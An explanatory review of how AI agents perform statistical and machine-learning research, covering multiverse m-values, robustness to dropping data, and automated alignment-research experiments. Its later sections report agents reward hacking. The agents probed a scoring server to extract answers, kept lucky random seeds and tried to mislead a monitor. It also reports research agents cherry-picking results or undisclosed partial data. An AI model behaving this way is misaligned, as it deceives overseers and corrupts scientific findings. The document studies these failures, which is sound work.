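An AI agent checked each of the 160 reported analyses and repaired its standard errors or tests where needed. An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.4 then passed 137 of them (86%) as free of major methodological errors. People with PhD-level training in statistics later judged 40 of the analyses without knowing that agents had produced them. Three people judged each analysis, and a majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

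The reviewers read a summary of the chosen specification, with about as much detail as a published paper gives and no mention of the other 99 models.

The reviews are better evidence that many of the analyses look acceptable to experts than that any particular one is sound. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another. The AI's verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. If the AI passed these 40 at its usual rate, two unrelated sets of verdicts would match about as often:

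0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 0.70.

Miao and colleagues prefer an agreement score designed for cases where most items pass, and on that score the match was moderate, at 0.52.

In the original experiment, human researchers scored each other's methods without knowing whose they were. Borjas and Breznau found that strongly pro- and anti-immigration teams received lower scores than moderate ones. In a working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, they add that the lower-rated models helped produce the differences between the two extremes. Miao and colleagues found no significant difference in pass rates between agents given opposing beliefs, but that comparison leaves out neutral agents, and a pass-or-fail verdict can miss a modest drop in quality.

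### The m-value

If a reviewer can't tell from one analysis whether its result is unusual, they can generate the results of other plausible analyses and see where the reported one falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), the probability that a plausible specification, drawn at random, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

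Let t be the reported result and T the result of a randomly drawn specification. Then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

The doubling allows for results that are extreme in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test. Unlike a p-value, which reflects how the result would vary with new data under the same analysis, an m-value reflects how it would vary with another analysis of the same data.

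The Agentic Bootstrap estimates the m-value in four steps:

1. A language model writes several beliefs about the question. In the immigration study these were pro, anti and neutral.
2. Agents with each belief analyse the data repeatedly, and software records every model they fit, including the ones they discard.
3. An AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors.
4. The researcher finds where the reported result falls among the rest and doubles the smaller tail.

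Suppose agents produce 200 acceptable analyses, and four of them have a Z-statistic of −4 or lower. If a published paper reports a Z of −4, the lower tail is 4/200, or 0.02, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.04. If the paper instead reports a Z of −1, and 60 of the 200 analyses are at or below that value, the m-value is 0.6, so the result is typical of what other analysts would have found.

For the immigration question, 60 agent runs produced about 6,000 models for around $100, and 4,392 passed review. Of these, 71% had a negative estimate. The middle 95% of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

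### Human results in the tails

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If those analyses were random draws from the agents' distribution, about 5% of them (45) would have an m-value below 0.05, and about 1% would have one below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% (about 121) and 1.8%.

The excess was larger among significant findings. Of the human analyses with a p-value below 0.05, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

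Selection would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between the people and the agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had used. The agents' analyses had also been through a review that the human ones had not, and a human analysis with a serious error could easily fall in the tail. The teams averaged about 21 reported analyses each, so most of the 897 are not a single favourite from a long list.

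A correct analysis can get a low m-value if most agents neglect a necessary correction, because its result will then be unusual. Faulty analyses by the agents can also make an extreme human result look less unusual. One human analysis had a Z-statistic of −12.2 but an m-value of 0.03, which means that about 1.5% of the agents' approved analyses, some 66 of them, were at least that extreme. The data have only about 107 combinations of country and year, so Z-statistics of that size may come from treating people in the same country as independent. If so, the reviewer approved some faulty analyses, and these raised the human analysis's m-value.

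### Which analyses count as plausible

An m-value depends on the set of analyses behind it, even when the data and the published analysis stay the same. Suppose that half of the 200 analyses in the invented example used immigrant stocks and half used flows, and that all four extreme results came from stocks. If the agents had used only stocks, about eight of the 200 results would have been that extreme, and the m-value would have been 0.08. If they had used only flows, the m-value would have been zero.

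Miao and colleagues tested one source of this dependence by rebuilding the set with Codex and GPT-5.4. The new m-values ranked the human analyses in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, and the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 in 93% of cases. They disagreed on about 63 analyses, a large number given that the original version had flagged only 121. The ranking is fairly robust to the choice of agent, but classification by the 0.05 cutoff is less so.

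The beliefs and instructions stayed the same in that test. A third of the runs used agents with anti-immigration beliefs, a third used agents with pro-immigration beliefs and a third used neutral agents, though there is no reason to think researchers divide this way. The agents also started from a cleaned dataset, and their instructions listed seven kinds of choice to vary: the outcome, the exposure, the statistical method, the sample, the period, the construction of variables and the controls. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a stated set of analyses, and that researchers must report how they generated that set.

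Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, argue that lists of analytic choices written in advance miss some that analysts actually make. In their system, language models read the code and report of each finished analysis, extract the decisions, and merge those that differ only in wording. The models then group alternatives into a "fork", a single question with several possible answers, when one analyst could not sensibly combine them.

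Balaji and colleagues applied this to 223 analyses of the football data, 204 by Bertran and colleagues' agents and 19 by human teams, and found 317 forks. Of the most frequently used decision points, 60% had no counterpart in the fixed list that Bertran and colleagues had used to classify their agents' choices. Two of the forks most strongly associated with the agents' verdicts were how to calculate standard errors and what to do with players who had no skin-tone rating. Because nobody assigned the choices at random, these associations don't establish that the choices caused the verdicts.

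Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in an analyst's code but not in its report. That estimate is uncertain, because it roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues had a different model do the reading. Still, a reviewer who works from a written summary, as Miao and colleagues' reviewers did, could not assess such decisions.

The 60% figure applies to one list for one dataset, and Miao and colleagues' seven categories are broader. But those categories don't mention missing data, so nothing in the instructions would have prompted an agent to vary how it handled missing data. ForkSCOPE is itself brittle, since repeated runs on identical input found between 281 and 317 forks, though the instability was mostly among rare forks. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one full run reappeared in a second.

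### A belief that barely moved the estimates

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result on the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), which appeared a month before Miao and colleagues' paper. They tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, running each agent 20 times under three prompts. The default prompt contained no belief. In the second, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. In the third, confirmatory prompt, they told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

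The stated belief left the average estimate almost unchanged. It moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the belief. The confirmatory prompt also had little effect on the estimates. The share that was significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, and both changes were within the margin of error. But the verdicts of one agent changed completely:

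| Runs concluding that immigration reduces support | Default | Stated belief | Confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code could reach different conclusions from similar sets of estimates because each set was so large. Under the default prompt, it fitted an average of 53 models per run. If 19% of the estimates are significantly negative, it could cite about ten of them to support a one-sided conclusion.

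Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to plans that lacked an explicit decision rule. One such rule would be "support the hypothesis if at least four of the six outcomes are significantly negative". Claude Code wrote an explicit rule in 11 of its 20 default plans but only eight of its 20 confirmatory plans. At least ten of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule supported the hypothesis.

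The paper's own counts suggest that missing rules are only part of the explanation. Under the confirmatory prompt, 18 runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it too. Under the default prompt, only two of the nine runs without a rule supported it. Whether the agent applied its rule at the end may matter more, since ten of the default conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with two of the confirmatory ones.

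### Why the two studies differ

The experiments with stated beliefs differed in several ways:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and no stated belief |
| Timing of choices | Revised after each round of results | Planned before any analysis |
| Instructions | Vary the analysis, then choose one main result | Follow the plan and do not tune the results |
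| Earlier research | Not mentioned | An earlier study had found no general effect |
| Estimate compared | The one result each agent chose | The average of all models in a run |

The last row explains some of the disagreement. Averaging all the models in a run captures the effect of exploration but not of selection, because each result counts equally whether or not the agent emphasises it. Alizadeh and colleagues could detect selection only in the verdict, where it appeared under the confirmatory prompt. Comparing opposite beliefs also gives a larger gap than comparing one belief with none, if each belief shifts the results in its own direction.

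Planning first probably explains much of the rest. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to choose their specifications before seeing any estimates. Miao and colleagues' agents did too in their first round, when opposing beliefs made almost no difference. The gap grew only once the agents could see which choices gave which answers.

This explanation is untested, because neither team changed these features one at a time. The two teams also used different models, and 20 runs per prompt are too few to rule out a moderate effect of belief on the verdicts, such as the rise from two to five for Claude Code. A direct test would give Miao and colleagues' agents the same opposing beliefs but make half of them commit to a plan first, then compare the two halves on both the average of all their models and the one result each agent chose.

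## Findings that rest on a few observations

An AI analyst can notice that a few extreme values may be distorting a result and still report it. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tested whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity, the share of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme outliers in the data but fitted a linear regression anyway and reported a highly significant association. A Spearman test, which uses the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves, found no significant association.

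Linear regression fits the line with the smallest total squared error, so a point far from the rest can pull the line towards itself. In a rank-based test, the largest value gets the top rank whether it is twice or a thousand times the next value.

The regression tests for a straight-line relationship and the Spearman test for any steady rise or fall, so a non-significant Spearman result doesn't prove that mutations and purity are unrelated. But the strong evidence for a relationship came from a handful of tumours, and a reader can't tell that from a p-value.

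The many-analyst studies held the data fixed and varied the specification. A finding can also be brittle under a single specification if removing a few observations reverses it.

### 425 hypothesis tests

Miao, Mu and colleagues built P-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often agents get such tests wrong. Its 425 tasks use real data from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics course notes. Each task gives the agent a question, a dataset and a description of the variables, but no method. The agent writes and runs code, then returns a p-value and says whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. The reference answer, which the agent doesn't see, comes from rerunning the reference analysis.

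The team classed 222 tasks as hard, either because they need a specialised method or because the team had deliberately added a problem, such as outliers, to the data.

The looser of two scores requires only the right verdict, while the stricter one also requires a p-value close to the reference. If the reference is 0.01, for example, the stricter score accepts p-values from about 0.002 to 0.038.

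The team then trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and named the trained models Fisher-R1. The training tasks used simulated data, so a program could calculate the right answer to each. The team first trained the models to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for a p-value close to the reference and 10% for the right verdict.

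| Model | Easy: verdict | Easy: strict | Hard: verdict | Hard: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| 7B, after training | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| 14B, before training | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| 14B, after training | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |

GPT-5.4 reached the right verdict on 58.3% of the hard tasks, which is poor given that guessing at random would be right half the time. Newer models may do better. The untrained 7B model scored below 50% because unfinished analyses count as wrong.

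Much of the improvement came from completing more analyses. In one run of all 425 tasks, training cut the 7B model's failures to produce a usable analysis from 185 to 36, and its wrong choices of method from 50 to 29. The model also learned to use rank-based tests, and its successes on the 55 tasks that called for a Spearman test rose from 7 to 42. But after training, its strict score was only 23% on data that the team had deliberately damaged, up from 12%, compared with 57% on clean data.

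The strict score probably overstates the number of real mistakes. Miao, Mu and colleagues accept that several methods may be defensible for the same task, yet each task has only one reference p-value. An agent that makes a different reasonable choice can be marked wrong.

### The smallest set that changes the answer

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, propose a test that looks for the smallest share of the data whose removal would change a study's conclusion, either by reversing the sign of the result, making it lose significance, or producing a significant result in the opposite direction. A rank-based test limits the influence of outliers, but it doesn't show how many observations a result depends on.

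Surveys miss some people, and a policy usually affects a population that differs somewhat from the sample. A conclusion that depends on 0.1% of the sample may fail in a population only slightly different from it.

The obvious way to test whether a finding rests on a few observations is to remove every possible small group in turn and rerun the analysis, but the number of groups quickly becomes too large. With 400 observations, there are about 1.05 billion ways to remove four. At one second per analysis, checking them all would take over 33 years. With 1,000 observations, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to remove ten.

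Broderick and colleagues replace this search with an approximation. Every observation starts with a weight of 1, and removing it means changing its weight to 0. An observation's influence score is the rate at which the result changes with its weight, measured at a weight of 1. If the score is positive, the observation pushes the result up, so removing it should lower the result by roughly the score. To estimate the effect of removing a group, the method adds up the scores of its members.

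Software finds the 1% of observations that do most to keep a result positive by scoring each one and taking those with the largest scores. This requires running the original analysis once, then doing a quick calculation for each observation.

For a simple average of N values, the influence score is

score = (value − average) / N.

Suppose 1,000 market traders try a new payment app. Daily profit falls by $0.10 for 990 of them and rises by $15 for the other ten. The average change is

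(990 × −0.10 + 10 × 15) / 1,000 = +0.051,

or a gain of about five cents. Each of the ten successful traders has an influence score of (15 − 0.051) / 1,000, or 0.01495. Their scores add up to 0.1495, so the predicted average without them is

0.051 − 0.1495 = −0.0985.

The true average without them is −0.10. The prediction is slightly off because the formula still divides by 1,000 when only 990 traders remain.

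Removing four of the ten is enough to make the average negative. Without those four, the predicted average is −0.0088 and the true one is −0.0090. The smallest share that changes the sign is therefore 0.4%.

### One household in 16,500

Broderick and colleagues applied the test to a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in Mexico. With about 16,500 households, it was the largest of the seven microcredit trials they examined. Access to loans appeared to reduce business profit by $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for local prices, with a standard error of $5.88. The effect was not statistically significant.

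One household had an influence score large enough to change the sign of the estimate. When the team removed it and reran the regression, the estimate rose to +$0.40 and the standard error fell to $3.19, so this household had contributed most of the noise. Removing 15 households gave a significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

The original result was already compatible with a small gain or a small loss, so the change of sign alone overturns little. Removing 15 households is more troubling because it replaces "no clear effect" with a clear benefit. But the team chose those households to raise the estimate, so the new result isn't evidence that the loans worked.

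In a trial of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of some effects on health. Some results overturned by removing so little data had looked very precise by the usual measures. In a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash payments to poor families, trimming outliers in the outcome did not always make the results less sensitive to such removals. Other results held when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

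### Sensitive results can be precise and true

In the trader example, the standard error is about 0.048, so the average gain is only 1.1 standard errors above zero. An ordinary significance test would already give reason for caution.

Now suppose 100,000 traders try the app, with the same 1% succeeding. The average is still +0.051, but the standard error falls to 0.0048, putting the gain more than ten standard errors above zero. Yet removing 341 traders, or 0.34%, still makes the average negative. The standard error is small because a new random sample of this size would almost certainly include about 1,000 successful traders. The removal test shows how the average would change if the population had fewer of them.

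Broderick and colleagues express this as a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the size of the change needed to reverse the conclusion. The noise, σ, is roughly the standard error multiplied by √N, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. According to the approximation, removing a share α of the data can reverse the conclusion only if

signal / σ ≤ √(α(1 − α)).

For α = 1%, the limit is about 0.0995. The traders' ratio is 0.051 / 1.5, or 0.034, in both the small sample and the large one. A ratio below the limit doesn't guarantee a reversal, which also depends on the top 1%'s share of the total influence. Here the successful traders account for almost all of that influence.

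Removing a small share of the observations can overturn a finding even when the data has no outliers and the model is correct. For example, 100,000 values drawn from a normal distribution with a true mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1 will typically have an average about six standard errors above zero. Removing the largest 1% would lower that average below zero, to about −0.007.

A sensitive finding can still be true. If the ten traders' profits are real, the app does raise average profit, and removing those traders hides part of its effect. A tax office that wants to know total profit can use the average, but a trader deciding whether to use the app would want to know that 99% of users lose money. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep such results but be more cautious about applying them to other populations.

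### When influence scores miss the problem

If a rerun without the selected observations reverses the result, the sensitivity is certain, however the software chose them. But when influence scores find no such group, one may still exist. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, a team that includes Broderick, give several examples. In each of these, removing less than 1% of the data changes the sign of a regression slope, or about 1% in the two simulations with ten removed points, but the influence scores fail to find the change:

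| Data | Observations removed | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | about 1 | about −1 |
| Simulated, a distant cluster | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 | −0.99 |
| Simulated, most points at nearly the same horizontal position | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40 | −1.04 |
| House prices and pool size | 3 of 340 | 207.78 | −6.66 |
| Activity of two genes in mouse brain cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 | −0.003 |

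In a regression, an observation's influence score is the product of a measure of how unusual its explanatory variables are and its residual, the vertical distance between the observation and the fitted line. An extreme enough outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual is nearly zero. Its influence score is therefore tiny, even though it determines the slope, and the method removes an ordinary point instead.

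Points in a distant cluster hide one another's effect, which statisticians call masking. If an analyst removes one point from a cluster of ten, the other nine keep the line nearly where it was. Each point seems to matter little, and adding up the ten small effects greatly underestimates the effect of removing all ten. Calculating the effect of each single removal exactly doesn't solve this, because the analyst is still adding up separate effects.

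The gene data come from single cells in the visual cortex of mice. Cells with more activity in the gene *Vip* also tended to have more in *Gad1*. Huang and colleagues used influence scores to search for a group of cells whose removal would reverse this association, but found none, even when they allowed the removal of 656 cells, or 1%. With another method, they found a group of 172 cells that was enough to reverse it.

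But the 0.26% figure overstates the result's fragility. The *Vip* reading was zero in 99.5% of cells, so only about 330 cells had any *Vip* activity, and the 172 removed cells could be around half of those. The slope after their removal, −0.003, is practically zero, so removing them eliminates the association but gives no real evidence of an opposite one.

The method that found the 172 cells removes the single most influential observation, refits the regression, recalculates every observation's effect and repeats. Removing the first few points of a cluster reveals the effect of the others. This "greedy" method succeeded on all of Huang and colleagues' simulated and real datasets, although specially constructed data can make it fail. It took about 75 seconds on 75,000 observations with 50 variables, compared with 0.03 seconds for influence scores. Huang and colleagues also recommend plotting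 the data, since a plot would make many of these outliers obvious.

### When the evidence itself is wrong

The removal test shows what happens without certain observations, but an agent may also receive observations that are wrong. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (September 2026), Lyu, Ma and colleagues tested how eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, handle such errors. They turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier answers. Each model worked separately through a correct version and a version with one alteration. One of the 13 kinds of alteration affected data and statistical evidence, for example by introducing an implausible measurement or an unsupported claim of significance.

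Two of the benchmark's measures gave very different results:

- Task accuracy is the share of tasks in which the final answer matches the original correct answer and the agent reached it by valid steps.
- Task progression is the share of turns, from the altered one onwards, in which the agent completes the current step and produces what the next step needs. It is averaged over tasks.

With altered data and statistical evidence, accuracy fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model, and average accuracy fell from 93.9% to 49.5%. Progression fell by less than 4 points for every model, and its average went from 99.5% to 97.3%. The agents kept completing steps and passing results forward, but many of those results were wrong. A user who only checked that each step had finished would have seen almost no difference.

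One example compares the share of genetic variants that are missense, meaning they change a protein, in patients and in a control group of parents. In the correct table, two of the parents' six variants and two of the patients' 19 are missense, a difference of 22.8 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues relabelled one of the parents' missense variants as synonymous, meaning it doesn't change the protein. The agent accepted the label and reported a difference of 6.1 points.

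Deleting that row instead would have given 9.5 points, so a removal test on the correct table would have shown that more than half of the difference depended on one of the 25 rows.

The alterations are errors rather than defensible choices, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how brittle the original findings were. The agents also aren't responsible for all of the drop, because an agent could analyse the altered table perfectly and still get a different answer from the original. Without another source, an agent may be unable to tell that a single plausible label is wrong. The scoring could also have exaggerated the drop, because a run counted as correct only if both Claude Opus 5 and the human assessors accepted it. Any extra disagreement over the altered runs would have lowered their scores.

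With altered data and statistical evidence, 58% of failures appeared at least two turns after the alteration, when the agent first used the affected information. Across all 13 kinds of alteration, 83% of the failures that spread beyond their first turn were still present at the end of the task.

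## Machine-learning results produced by AI researchers

AI agents now also do research on AI itself. They propose a training method, write the code, train a model, check its score and try again. A typical finding is that a method raises a certain score, and the obvious way to test its robustness is to run the method on other data or another model.

Anthropic published a large experiment of this kind, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

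### Performance gap recovered

In the main task, a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion parameters and learns from labels produced by Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a teacher with half a billion parameters that makes many mistakes. The agents had to find a training method that keeps the student from copying those mistakes.

Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR). It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels. In other words,

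PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the student's performance after training on correct labels.

If the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative PGR. Because the gap in this example is only 20 points, a chance difference of one point in accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

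### 0.97 against 0.23

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and could share results on a forum and send its predictions to a server for scoring.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the human score, but their lead was much smaller.

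The comparison favours the agents in other ways. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 110 hours, and these two were tuning existing methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods before a final test. The score of 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts, and part of it may be luck.

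### New tasks and a production model

The researchers next tested two of the agents' best methods on tasks that the agents had not used in their search, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was half its original score but still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

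The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

That method treats the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. It first asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, then combines the two sources with Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on similar examples, while the student gives reply B an 80% chance of being better. The odds in favour of A are

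(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.58,

or a probability of 37%, so the method overrules the teacher. If the student gives B only a 52% chance, the probability of A is 68% and the teacher's label stands.

Wen and colleagues think the production test failed for a similar reason. On the production data, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they drew out those preferences badly, because they asked only for a one-word choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first. This explanation is plausible but untested. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so it is unclear from the result which mattered.

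Anthropic calls the method that failed in production the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The report describes no production test of the method that scored 0.97. The failure therefore leaves the claim of usefulness at production scale unsupported, but it doesn't show that the best method would also fail there.

### Gaming the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks:

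- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which worked. They also worked out which model had written each program, because some models were right more often.
- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and kept the luckiest result.
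- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time.

The last trick is simple when each question has only two possible answers. On a test with 1,000 questions, changing one answer moves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The score rises if the new answer is correct and falls if the old one was. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

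Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks. But limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder or differently sourced questions didn't expose the dataset shortcuts either, because those questions had the same patterns. For example, the most common answer to a competition problem may also be correct in another year's competition.

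### A second attempt with several benchmarks

In April, Anthropic suggested letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents searched in parallel for a training method that improved three to five benchmarks at once.

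The score again measured the share of a gap that a method closed, but the ceiling was now a perfect result. If an untrained model scores 0.6 on a benchmark and the trained one scores 0.9, the method has closed

(0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 75%

of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0.

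The researchers also closed some of the loopholes from April. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A monitoring model read each method's code before training, and a separate benchmark for each behaviour stayed hidden throughout.

The agents' top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers picked one leading method for each behaviour and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the improvement held. These methods also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the replies. The researchers used the hidden benchmarks to pick the methods for these later tests but never used Petri for selection, so the Petri results are less biased evidence.

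The claim that these methods preserve general ability is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With their sample sizes, only a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted as clear. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. None of these drops is significant alone, but if the results were independent, all ten would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. Some of the comparisons share a baseline, so they aren't fully independent, but the pattern still suggests that the methods weaken instruction-following.

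### Why one benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues also had agents search using only one benchmark, as the April agents had with the chat task. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

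They repeated this on a larger scale for jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests. There were three teams of eight agents, and each team worked on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but the winning methods barely changed the average score on the tests their teams had not used.

This makes overfitting to the chat task a more likely explanation for April's weak transfer. It can't be the whole explanation, because April's best method did very well on mathematics. Chen and colleagues also didn't rerun the April methods, which still have no demonstrated benefit on a production model. The August result instead supports the claim that agents can find methods that work beyond the original tests when they have to improve results on several tests at once.

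### Against human researchers

Anthropic reports that on deception, the best methods from several automated runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. This compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

Twenty-eight researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods and learned from each result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

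They also point out that picking the highest of 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. For example, if all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. This bias is too small to explain the gap between 85% and 20%, but it could matter if the results were closer.

The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

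### A production-grade checkpoint

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

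This result is more encouraging than the test on Sonnet 4, but it comes from a different kind of test. In April, the researchers took a method that agents had found on small models and tried it on a production model. In August, the agent searched directly on the large model, so its method didn't have to transfer. The 65% also doesn't come from held-out data, because Petri supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

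Monitoring in the main experiment found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent reran an existing method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of the 39 became a reported result. The count depends on Opus 4.8 catching other copies of itself, and Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating.

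### Tests for four faults

Anthropic's researchers found most of the tricks by watching agents work. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) instead built tests for four specific faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both systems and their models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current agents.

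The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training. A model had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

**Favourable benchmarks.** Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each had to choose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to very hard. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score for each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it could not.

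To test for data leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory had done so. But The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data, or made up its own, in five of 20 runs, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. Agent Laboratory's papers did not disclose this, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either. This is a cruder problem than the leakage through normalization in the cancer study.

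**Misuse of metrics.** The systems could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the researchers had arranged the errors so that one would look better. Neither system consistently chose the better-looking measure. The order of the measures in the instructions influenced Agent Laboratory's choice. When one measure was listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when the other was listed first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as training loss.

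**Selection after the fact.** Each system had to choose the best of five experiments. In the original version, the experiment with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. The researchers then reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test results, as it should at this stage, would have chosen the same experiment both times.

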